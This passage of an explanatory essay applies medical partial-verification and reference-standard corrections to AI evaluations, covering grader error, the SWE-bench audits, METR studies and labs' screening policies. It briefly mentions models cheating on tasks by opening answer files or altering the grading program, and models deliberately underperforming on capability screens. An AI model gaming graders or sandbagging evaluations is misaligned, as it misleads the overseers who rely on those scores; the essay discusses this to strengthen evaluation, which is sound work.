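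Reweighting also assumes that the tested tasks in each stratum resemble the untested ones. METR's experience suggests this may not hold, since its time horizons moved even though its method accounts for task length. Reweighting also can't correct for a type of task that is missing from the test. If 20% of the real work needs judgement and the test includes no such tasks, a model that scores 90% on everything else could have a true success rate anywhere from 72% to 92%.

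## Partial verification: when only some results are checked

Reference standards are often expensive, painful or risky, so doctors usually order one after a positive index test and leave most patients with a negative result unchecked. If researchers calculate accuracy from the checked patients alone, they count a much larger share of the cases the test detected than of the cases it missed, so they overestimate sensitivity. They also count many of the test's false alarms but few of the healthy people it correctly cleared, so they underestimate specificity.

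AI evaluators create the same problem when they read only the attempts that a grader passed, or when they study a model in depth only if it did well on a quick screen. The arithmetic of the correction that Begg and Greenes published for medical studies in 1983 also applies to AI evaluations, if evaluators check at least some of the negatives.

### A heart scan with few checked negatives

Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, apply the correction to data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. The reference standard was an angiogram, an invasive X-ray of the heart's arteries. Doctors performed one on 30% of patients with a positive scan but only 3.5% of those with a negative scan.

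| | Disease | No disease | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan positive | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Scan negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Among the 471 checked patients, sensitivity is 195 out of 200, or 97.5%, and specificity is 39 out of 271, or 14.4%. On these figures, the scan would miss hardly any disease but give most healthy people a false alarm.

Begg and Greenes's method estimates how many unchecked patients had the disease from the checked patients with the same scan result. Of the checked positives, 45.7% had the disease. If the same share applies to all 1,423 positives, about 650 had it and 773 did not. Of the checked negatives, 11.4% had the disease. If that share applies to all 1,265 negatives, about 144 had it and 1,121 did not. Sensitivity is then 650 out of 794, or 81.9%, so the scan misses nearly one diseased patient in five, rather than the one in forty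 implied by the uncorrected figure. Specificity is 1,121 out of 1,894, or 59.2%.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result given disease, and the theorem expresses it through probabilities that run the other way:

sensitivity = P(positive) × P(disease | positive) / [P(positive) × P(disease | positive) + P(negative) × P(disease | negative)].

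Everyone took the index test, so researchers know how common positive and negative results are. They know the probability of disease given each result only for the patients they checked. The method puts those figures in place of the unknown ones. If n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative results, and p₊ and p₋ are the shares of checked positives and checked negatives with the disease, then

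sensitivity = n₊p₊ / (n₊p₊ + n₋p₋)

specificity = n₋(1 − p₋) / [n₊(1 − p₊) + n₋(1 − p₋)].

The corrected sensitivity is much less precise than the uncorrected one appears to be. Its 95% confidence interval is 68% to 93%, compared with 95% to nearly 100% before the correction. The estimate of missed disease depends on the five patients who had a negative scan and turned out to be ill, each representing about 29 patients with a negative scan.

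### What the correction assumes

The substitution is valid only if the checked patients with a given result are typical of all patients with that result, so the decision to check may depend on the result but not on anything else connected with the disease. Researchers can relax this condition for features they have recorded by calculating separately for each group of patients who share them. When Arifin and Yusof took the patients' age into account, the estimated sensitivity rose from 82% to 84%.

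These corrections cannot adjust for factors that nobody recorded. For example, a cardiologist may send a patient with a negative scan for an angiogram because the patient looks unwell, so the patients with negative scans who are checked are sicker than those who are not. Arifin and Yusof also fitted a model in which the decision to check could depend on the disease itself. Under this model, estimated sensitivity fell to 71%, specificity rose to 64%, and the share of negative scans that were correct fell from 89% to 70%. The two analyses use the same patients but make different assumptions about the 2,217 who were never checked, so the data alone cannot show which is closer to the truth.

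*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values need no correction when checking depends only on the test result. AI evaluators can therefore take the share of checked negatives that were wrong, apply it directly to the unchecked ones, and correct a model's score without working out the grader's sensitivity.

### One thousand graded attempts

Suppose a grader marks 1,000 attempts by a model, passing 400 and failing 600. Experts check all 400 passes and find that 340 are real successes. They also check 60 of the fails, chosen at random, and find that 12 were real successes which the grader had wrongly rejected. (All these numbers are invented, and the example treats the experts' checks as correct.)

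| | Real success | Real failure | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passed | 340 | 60 | 0 | 400 |
| Grader failed | 12 | 48 | 540 | 600 |

The checked attempts alone give a sensitivity of 340 out of 352, or 97%, and a specificity of 48 out of 108, or 44%. But the experts checked only a tenth of the fails, so each of those 60 attempts represents ten. The 600 fails therefore contain an estimated 120 real successes and 480 real failures, which makes sensitivity 340 out of 460, or 74%, and specificity 480 out of 540, or 89%. The uncorrected figures would lead an evaluator to think that the grader almost never rejects good work and often accepts bad work, when it actually rejects about 26% of good work and accepts about 11% of bad work. Putting those uncorrected figures into the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a success rate of −38%, which is impossible and so shows that something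 is wrong.

The true success rate is 340 plus 120 out of 1,000, or 46%. An evaluator who corrected only some of the results would report something else:

| What the evaluator corrects | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| Passes only | 34% |
| Fails only | 52% |
| Both | 46% |

Checking only the passes can lower the score but never raise it, because the check can only find false passes, and checking only the fails has the opposite effect. In this example the raw score was six points too low, and a careful review of all 400 passes doubled the error to twelve points. If the evaluation had a threshold of 45%, the model's true score would be above it, but the raw score would be below it and the review would lower the score further.

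Reviewing a grader's passes brings the score closer to the truth only if false passes are more than twice as numerous as wrongly rejected successes. The two errors partly cancel in the raw score, so it is wrong by the difference between them. Once the false passes are removed, the score is wrong by the full number of rejected successes. For the grader in the example, the review helps when the model's true success rate is below about 18%. It is therefore useful when a model rarely succeeds, but it makes the score less accurate as the model improves past that point.

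If nobody reads any of the fails, the true success rate could be anywhere from 34% to 94%, because 340 successes are confirmed and all 600 fails could in principle be successes too. The random sample of 60 fails narrows the range to about six percentage points either side of 46%. A sample of 200 would narrow it to about three points either side.

The sample has to be random, or at least follow a recorded rule. Reviewers prefer to check fails that look like near misses, where they expect to find grading mistakes. Suppose 100 of the 600 fails are near misses, and that 60% of these and 12% of the other 500 are real successes. The reviewers read 30 near misses and 50 others, and find 18 and 6 real successes. Pooling these gives 24 out of 80, or 30%, which leads to an overall success rate of 52%. Scaling up each group separately gives 60 real successes in each, and the correct overall rate of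 46%. This correction requires a record of which attempts were near misses and how many of each kind the reviewers read.

### Why evaluators check one side

Evaluators have good reasons to read passing runs. A model may pass a task by cheating, such as by finding the answer in a file it was not meant to open or by altering the program that grades its work. A failed attempt to cheat does not raise the score, so a team worried about cheating will start with the passes. When successes are rare, the team may be able to read them all in an afternoon.

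Other teams check failures because a problem that strong models keep failing may itself be faulty. A well-documented example is OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that the company released in 2024.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

Each problem in SWE-bench comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change that solves the problem. The change counts as a success only if it passes all of the hidden tests, some of which check that it works and others that it has broken nothing else.

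The original tests had rejected correct solutions to some problems. Before releasing the Verified set, OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 problems. Three people read each one independently, and OpenAI kept 500. In 2026 the company checked how many faults remained, because the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers concluded that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

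In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for a problem about pylint, a program that checks Python code, tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A model could solve the problem correctly but fail because it used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

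These percentages apply to 138 problems on which o3 often failed, so they don't show that 59% of the benchmark is faulty. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems (16%) are faulty, and it gives no estimate for the other 362. Some kinds of fault are probably rarer among those. For example, models should often fail a test that requires an arbitrary function name, so a problem with such a test should have been among the 138. But models would consistently pass tests that are too lenient, so problems with those tests would never come up for review.

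The audit also counted faulty problems, while a score counts attempts. A model may fail a faulty problem because its solution was wrong, or pass because it happened to write what the tests required. To correct a score, evaluators would need to know how many failed attempts had actually solved the problem, and they can't derive that from the 59.4% figure.

The audit alone suggests that SWE-bench Verified makes models look weaker than they are, but OpenAI's evidence about passes suggests that it can also make them look stronger. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. For one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that this parameter had been added to Django around version 4.1, so its training data seems to have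 contained information about the real fix. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the set, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. Some of those passes may have had other explanations, but they show why correcting only the fails would have been unsafe.

OpenAI then checked every problem for memorised answers, whether or not models had solved it. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns on each problem to see what they could recall. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of some problems. OpenAI gives examples but does not say how many problems each model had memorised, so the results show that memorisation occurred but not how much it affected scores.

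The two faults also interact. A model exposed to the original fix can reproduce the function names and extra features that unfair tests require, and so pass where an equally skilled model without that exposure would fail. Scores then partly reflect how much each model was exposed to the answers.

The selective audit is enough to support OpenAI's conclusion that developers should stop using the benchmark to measure progress at the frontier. The best model had left about 96 problems unsolved, and at least 82 problems in the set were faulty, so further gains could easily come from memorization or luck on unfair tests. To estimate how good the models are, reviewers would need to judge each attempt in a random sample of passes and a random sample of fails.

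Checking the problems that models fail is still an efficient way to find faults. In 2024 three experts read each problem in advance and missed at least 82 faulty ones. Reviewers knew where to look after capable models had failed repeatedly for months. A team repairing a benchmark should use such failures to choose which problems to check, but estimating how much of the benchmark is faulty also requires a random sample of the rest.

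### A second audit and the tasks it left out

OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter examined all 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents and a researcher then reviewed the flagged tasks in depth and judged 200 broken, while a separate group of software engineers identified 249. The company estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

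Here the filter is the index test and a broken task is the target condition. Reviewers confirmed between 70% and 87% of the filter's flags, but we don't know how many broken tasks it missed, because the in-depth reviews covered only the flagged subset. If 10% of the other 445 tasks were broken, the total number of broken tasks would rise by about 44, to between 33% and 40% of the benchmark.

This audit found tests that could fail a correct solution and tests that checked so little that an incomplete one could pass. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in the second group, and the engineers named this fault as the most common issue for 9.4%. The best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so that model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of those passes may be deserved, because a correct solution can happen to satisfy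 an unfair test, but only a review of passing attempts could separate them from the undeserved ones.

Checking some of the unflagged tasks would have added fairly little work. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. A random sample of 45 unflagged tasks would have added 225 reviews, about 16% more. If none of the 45 had been broken, OpenAI could have said with 95% confidence that the filter had missed fewer than 30 tasks.

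### Screening models before deeper tests

Partial verification matters more at the model level, where a dangerous model may go unchecked. Developers start with cheap tests and save expensive ones for models that seem to need them. The Frontier Model Forum lists SWE-bench among the benchmarks developers commonly use for a first comparison between models, so the faults described above can affect which models are tested further.

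According to the Forum, models that developers expect to stay well below the frontier on broad measures "typically bypass" frontier capability assessments, and the early screening counts as sufficient evidence of lower risk. Some developers may also exempt training runs below a set amount of computing power, unless the model has a specialised purpose such as analysing biological sequences. A large jump in a dangerous area may lead to an immediate investigation. In medical terms, the positives go on to the reference standard, along with only a minority of the negatives.

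As an exception, the Forum says that an unexpectedly low score may also justify more thorough testing, because the evaluation may have been set up badly or the model may have deliberately underperformed. This rule is useful, but it applies only to surprising negatives. It would not cover a model whose true capability is just past a danger threshold but which scores slightly below it, as everyone predicted.

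The three leading developers' policies are more complicated than a rule that low scores end testing. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, whatever their scores. It analyses a newly released model separately, and sooner, if it judges the model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. A low initial assessment therefore only postpones the analysis of a released model. However, Anthropic may leave an internal model out of its Risk Reports if it decides that the model does not significantly add to the risks of misalignment or automated research.

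Even for released models, the policy does not specify which evaluations the company must run, and it allows similar models to share an analysis. Anthropic must explain its view of each model's risks, but it could base that explanation on the same kind of test that missed the ability. An earlier version of the policy tied comprehensive assessments to a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or to six months of accumulated improvements after initial training. Those triggers were better in that they did not depend on a screening score.

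In one area, Anthropic has also moved away from relying on a single threshold decision. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already committed to reporting on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published a report for Opus 4.6. The model therefore got the deeper analysis despite a negative result, as a medical researcher would want. The rule still depends on judging whether a model is clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

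Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* set out "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, a score at which a model may be approaching a critical capability level. The company intended to run them regularly on its most powerful models, and on any of these that might represent an exceptional advance. Google DeepMind (2025) kept these evaluations at the core of version 3 and described broader assessments that include comprehensive analyses of a model's capabilities. If a model scores below the alert threshold because the early warning evaluations missed a capability, that capability has to be found in the broader assessment or in a later round of tests.

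OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes automated "scalable evaluations", which can keep pace with frequent model updates, and expert-led "deep dives". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the deep dives happen less often. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews safeguards and can ask for further evaluation before a release. The group can therefore request deeper study after a low automated score, but whether it does so is left to its judgement.

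All three companies retest as their models change, so a low score is provisional. But repeating a screen does not verify its results. A screen that misses an ability because its tasks cover the wrong step of an attack will probably miss that ability again in the next model.

### Why misses stay unseen

Suppose developers screen 100 models, 20 of which have a dangerous ability. The screen flags 18 models, 12 with the ability and 6 without it. The developers study only those 18 in depth and correctly identify the 12, so they record 12 confirmed cases, 6 false alarms and no misses. The screen's sensitivity is 100% when measured on the models they studied. Its real sensitivity is 60%, because 8 of the 82 models it cleared also have the ability.

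The records could look like this for years. Every deep study is of a flagged model, so the only screening error it can reveal is a false alarm, and the developers come to believe that the screen is too cautious. They might reasonably raise its threshold, which would make it miss more.

Begg and Greenes's correction cannot be used when no negatives were checked, because it needs the share of checked negatives that were wrong. Arifin and Yusof mention a method for medical studies with this problem. It combines the results with prior information to estimate how common the disease is, then uses that estimate to work out the missed cases. For a disease, the prior information can come from earlier research, but nobody knows how common dangerous abilities are among AI models that passed a screen.

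Some misses will surface after release, when millions of people use a model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers learn from how earlier models behave in use, especially models that anyone can download. But a severe attack may be rare even if the model would make it much easier, and an attacker has no reason to report that a model helped, so a period with no known attacks is weak evidence that the screen was right.

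### The cost of checking negatives

Developers can reply that they cannot study every model in depth. The Forum doubts that running threat simulations on every model would be feasible or even informative. It suggests using them periodically to measure the general level of risk. The Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory took eight weeks, longer than the gap between some model releases.

Requiring more testing can also make the testing worse. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and the company found that this led its teams to prioritize frequency over thoroughness. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months partly to avoid rushed work. Requiring a deep study of every model could likewise produce 40 superficial studies, and the reference standard would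 then lose most of its value.

These are strong arguments against checking everything, but they do not apply to checking a sample. Checking a sample of individual attempts takes so little work that there is little excuse for leaving it out. The experts in the earlier example read all 400 passes, but they needed to read only 60 fails to discover that the grader had wrongly rejected a fifth of them.

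Verification is difficult at the model level because there are few models to sample. Suppose a developer clears 40 models, studies 10 of them at random and finds none with the ability. It still cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that 9 of the 40 have it. A sample of this size would reveal a very bad screen but is too small to confirm that a screen is good. Developers could build up checked negatives faster by pooling their results, but they would all need to use the same screen and the same deeper test, which they currently do not.

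A developer with a small budget does better to sample unevenly. Models just below the threshold are the most likely to be misses, so the developer might study each of these with a probability of one half, and each model far below the threshold with a probability of one tenth. With 10 models near the threshold and 30 far below, it would expect to study eight. It would then weight each model it studied by the inverse of that model's probability, so a miss near the threshold would count as 2 and a miss far below it as 10. Arifin and Yusof describe the same weighting for patients. The method works only if every cleared model has some chance of selection and the developer fixes the probabilities in advance.

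The deeper test could be a bottleneck assessment instead of a full threat simulation. The Forum says that a bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold takes between a few days and a couple of weeks. Developers could run one on a random share of the models that an automated comparison had cleared, and keep the simulations for cases that remained unclear. A bottleneck assessment is a weaker reference standard, so it would miss some abilities that a simulation would reveal, but it could still show that the first screen was letting capable models through.

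These studies also do not all have to finish before release. A study that ends two months after release cannot inform the original decision about that model, but the developer can still use it to judge how far to trust the screen on the next one. Developers can also add safeguards to a released model as long as they have not published its weights.

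## Imperfect and unequal reference standards

The example of 1,000 graded attempts treated the experts' checks as correct. Real experts make mistakes, and so do the automatic tests that often take their place. Some reference standards are also stricter with a grader's passes than with its fails, or include the test being assessed. Medical researchers call these last two faults differential verification bias and incorporation bias.

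### Separate mistakes and shared mistakes

A mistake in the reference standard can make a test look worse or better than it is, depending on whether the test makes the same mistake. In the example, 460 attempts were real successes and 540 were real failures. Suppose the experts misjudge 10% of each group, or 100 attempts in all.

| Experts' mistakes | Grader's measured sensitivity | Grader's measured specificity |
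|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 89% |
| 100, unrelated to the grader's mistakes | 67% | 83% |
| 100, all on attempts that the grader also gets wrong | 84% | 99% |

If the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the grader's, the grader correctly rejects most of the failures that the experts mislabel as successes, and the evaluator counts each rejection as an error. This lowers the measured accuracy of any grader that does better than chance. If the mistakes coincide, the evaluator counts them as agreement, and the grader looks better than it is. Real cases probably lie in between, since a wrong but plausible answer can fool both an expert and a grader.

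A result in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) may be partly due to mistakes shared by an AI classifier and the labels used for scoring. The researchers asked 51 high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with the classifier's help and once without. They had trained the classifier on labels from a public repository and scored the students against labels from the same repository, so a student who accepted one of the classifier's mistakes could earn a point if the repository had the same mistake.

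Against those labels, AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays without seeing the labels. They judged 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, AI help raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant.

The second result is weak evidence too. It uses about half as many images, and a student could have scored 78% by calling every knee diseased. The new graders also agreed with each other only moderately before they discussed the difficult cases. But changing the reference standard was enough to remove a significant benefit. An uplift study could have a similar problem if the AI model that marks the participants' work makes some of the same errors as the model that helped them. Participants who copied one of these errors would get credit for it, and the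 study would overstate the uplift.

### Two ways to correct a score

If the reference standard is good, evaluators can use it to correct a grader's score. In the example, the grader passed 40% of attempts, with a sensitivity of 73.9% and a specificity of 88.9%. The Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the true success rate of 46%, since (0.400 + 0.889 − 1) / (0.739 + 0.889 − 1) = 0.289 / 0.628 ≈ 0.46.

Prediction-powered inference reaches the same answer without using sensitivity or specificity. Experts check a random sample of the model's attempts, and the evaluator measures how far the grader's pass rate in that sample is from the experts' success rate:

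true rate = pass rate on unchecked attempts − (pass rate in the sample − experts' success rate in the sample).

Suppose the experts check 200 of the 1,000 attempts. In a typical sample, the grader would pass 80 attempts (40%) and the experts would find 92 real successes (46%). The grader's rate is six points too low, and adding six points to its 40% rate on the other 800 attempts gives 46%.

A tuned version, called PPI++, gives the grader less weight when its marks say little about the truth. It starts from the experts' success rate in the sample and adds λ × (pass rate on unchecked attempts − pass rate in the sample). Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. It also gives formulas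 for the variances, and applying them to the example, with 200 random checks, produces these 95% margins of error:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±9.9 points |
| Experts' 200 checks alone | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.7 points |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise here than an estimate from the expert checks alone. PPI++ is more precise, but only as precise as about 300 expert checks would be without a grader. A grader that misjudges 18% of attempts, like this one, can reduce the experts' work but cannot replace them.

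The gap widens with a worse grader. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen margin would be about 38 points either way, because the formula would divide by 0.2. The PPI++ margin would be 6.8 points, almost the same as for the experts alone.

The Rogan–Gladen formula is still more practical in one respect: it can reuse a grader's sensitivity and specificity measured on an earlier model, whereas prediction-powered inference needs experts to check some of each new model's attempts. This helps a developer who tests a new model every few weeks, provided that the grader is equally accurate on both models.

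When a model rarely succeeds, nearly all the uncertainty in a Rogan–Gladen estimate comes from the grader's specificity. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use multiplies the uncertainty about specificity by (1 − true rate)² and the uncertainty about sensitivity by (true rate)², so at a true rate of 2% the weights are 0.96 and 0.0004. They recommend starting with a small pilot of expert-labelled answers, perhaps ten correct and ten incorrect, and then collecting more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. For dangerous tasks at which models seldom succeed, that will usually mean labelling more incorrect answers.

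Neither method can correct mistakes in the reference standard. If the experts missed a tenth of the real successes and judged every failure correctly, both methods would give 41.4% in the example instead of 46%.

### When a grader's accuracy does not transfer

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested whether evaluators can measure a judge's accuracy once and use that measurement for two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, and two other AI models judged their responses. The paper summarises a judge's quality by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge no better than chance.

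On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The methods gave very different estimates of that lead:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one accuracy measurement for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
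| Rogan–Gladen, separate measurements | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate measurements | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with a shared measurement more than doubled the error. The corrected interval excluded zero, so an evaluator would have confidently reported the wrong conclusion. With separate measurements, the Rogan–Gladen interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead, and its interval missed the true value. Results were similar with the other judge, Gemma 4 31B.

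The paper recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before relying on a correction. These diagnostics can reveal a bad correction, but acceptable results do not establish that a correction is good. The problem was clear from them in biology but not in mathematics, where both values of J were higher than in biology and the interval for their difference included zero. Yet the shared correction in mathematics put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero, when its true lead was 0.3 points.

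These results come from small models and two particular judges, so the size of the errors may not carry over to frontier evaluations. The cause still applies, because under the formula any difference in the grader's accuracy between models enters the corrected comparison, divided by J. Having experts check even a few dozen of each new model's attempts would give some warning if the grader had become much less accurate.

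### A grader that reports no faults

Some graders miss so many faults that no formula can correct their results. *Catching One in Five* describes an agent that took orders for a coffee brand in Singapore and a built-in check that decided whether each simulated conversation had passed. In one batch, the check caught two of the nine recurring faults that human reviewers found. In a later batch, it failed none of the 100 conversations, although the reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects.

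The expected rate of reported faults is sensitivity × true rate, plus any false alarms. If sensitivity is zero and there are no false alarms, the reported rate is 0% whether the true rate is 1% or 90%. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives zero, or a negative number if the assumed specificity is below 100%. If sensitivity is known to be 20%, zero reports in 100 conversations put the true fault rate at no more than about 15%, at 95% confidence, but if sensitivity could be zero, the same result sets no upper limit on the true rate.

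The way the developers had connected the system partly explains the zero. Its AI judge scored each conversation on understanding the customer's intent, using the brand's voice, and personalisation, and it wrote notes on suspected bugs. Neither the scores nor the notes affected the final pass or fail, which depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes, 114 of them about orders confirmed wrongly or errors in the shopping cart. It filed 113 of those 114 under "brand voice". The zero is therefore poor evidence about how well AI models can spot faults, but it does suggest that evaluators need to test the whole grading system, including the step that turns a judge's comments into a verdict.

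The human reviewers missed faults as well. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, one found faults in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. A single reviewer is therefore an imperfect reference standard for this work, and the batch of 100 may well contain more than 23 defects.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a positive result usually means success at a harmful task, so the equivalent finding is that a model passed none of the tasks. That finding needs the same support. Evaluators could give the grader solutions they know to be correct, preferably written in several ways, and count how many it accepts.

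### Automatic tests and human reviewers

In software, people can review code that automatic tests have already scored, which allows a direct comparison between the tests and a more demanding reference standard. METR has made this comparison twice.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that all 15 needed further work before a project could accept them.

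All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission. Four cases are too few to estimate how often the tests pass unacceptable submissions. If half of all passing submissions were acceptable, reviewers would still reject all four about one time in sixteen. METR also had no comparable figure for code written by people, so the result could partly reflect strict reviewers.

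The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), dealt with both problems. Four project maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models, covering 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, without being told which changes were AI-written. They accepted 68% of the human solutions, although the projects had originally merged all of them.

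METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 100%. It assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI code as often as good human code, and that they never accept bad code. If they accept some bad code, the true rate is lower than the adjusted one. If some maintainers recognised the human solutions, the 68% is too high and the adjusted rates are too low.

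After the adjustment, acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 35 points. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for inconsistent maintainers. The gap also seemed to grow over time, but that trend was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

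### A different check for passes and fails

METR sent every passing change to the maintainers but assumed the maintainers would have rejected every failing one. This is close to differential verification, where a lenient or careless check of either group can hide one of the grader's two types of error.

In the example of 1,000 attempts, suppose that experts rerun all 400 passes and correctly find 60 false ones, but only skim the 600 fails and notice half of the 120 real successes among them. They would count 340 + 60 = 400 successes, a rate of 40%. This equals the grader's own score, so the review would seem to confirm a figure that is six percentage points too low. The grader's measured sensitivity would be 85% instead of the true 74%.

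METR tested its assumption on a small scale. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid code for only one problem. With so few cases, the true share could be as high as 19%. The five models failed the tests in 210 of 475 attempts, so at that rate about 40 more changes would have been acceptable. The unadjusted gap would then fall from 35 points to about 27, and the main finding would still hold.

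This is compatible with the audit of SWE-bench Verified, in which reviewers found serious faults in 59% of the problems that a strong model often failed, because a weak solution to a faulty problem is still weak. OpenAI gives a reason to expect any such benchmark to reject some good solutions. Developers write the tests for a particular change, not as a general definition of a correct solution. As models improve, a larger share of the solutions that fail these tests may be good, so METR's figure of one in 27 may not hold.

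How to interpret the gap between tests and maintainers also depends on the target condition. Maintainers rejected some changes because they did not work or broke other code, and others because of poor style. All of those reasons matter to a company that wants to replace programmers, so for that purpose the automatic score overstates what the model can do. An attacker may not care whether a working exploit follows a project's style guide. The right reference standard for that danger is whether the code works, and acceptance by maintainers would understate the model's ability. METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do, because they had only one try and did not get the feedback a human contributor would.

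### Human times as a reference standard

METR's time horizon measures AI systems against the time people take to complete tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR set task lengths by timing people with relevant expertise. If those times are wrong, the horizon is wrong too, even when the grading is perfect.

The longest tasks have the weakest human data. In its January 2026 suite, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In the old suite, it had timed people on six of 14. These long tasks strongly affect the results for the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says she does not take the 12 hours literally, partly because the times for many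 of the long tasks are guesses.

Measured times can also be too short, because METR averages the times of people who succeeded and leaves out those who failed. If one person finishes a task in four hours and two others give up after eight, METR's method makes it a four-hour task, although most people evidently need more than eight hours. A model that can do the task then gets too little credit. In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

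In this respect the human reference standard makes models look less capable than they are. Other errors could make them look more or less capable. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. For Opus 4.6, that would mean a horizon of about 28 hours or about 5 hours. Having few attempts at each task added much less uncertainty, widening the intervals by 14%.

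METR had considered a related problem, that a task's difficulty for models can differ from its length for people. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) described the effect of allowing for this as unclear, but relatively unlikely to move results outside the existing intervals. ErnestScribbler's figure for Opus 4.6 is compatible with that, since 5 and 28 hours are both roughly within the model's interval. But an interval that wide is little help for deciding whether a model has passed a threshold of, say, 16 hours.

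Growth rates are safer, because an error that changes all task lengths by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with difficulty does change it. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert. The newest models' estimated horizons would then be too low, and progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

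### When the test and the answer key share a source

Incorporation bias makes a test and its reference standard agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Observed, Curated, Reused*, measured a closely related bias in software that helps doctors diagnose rare diseases.

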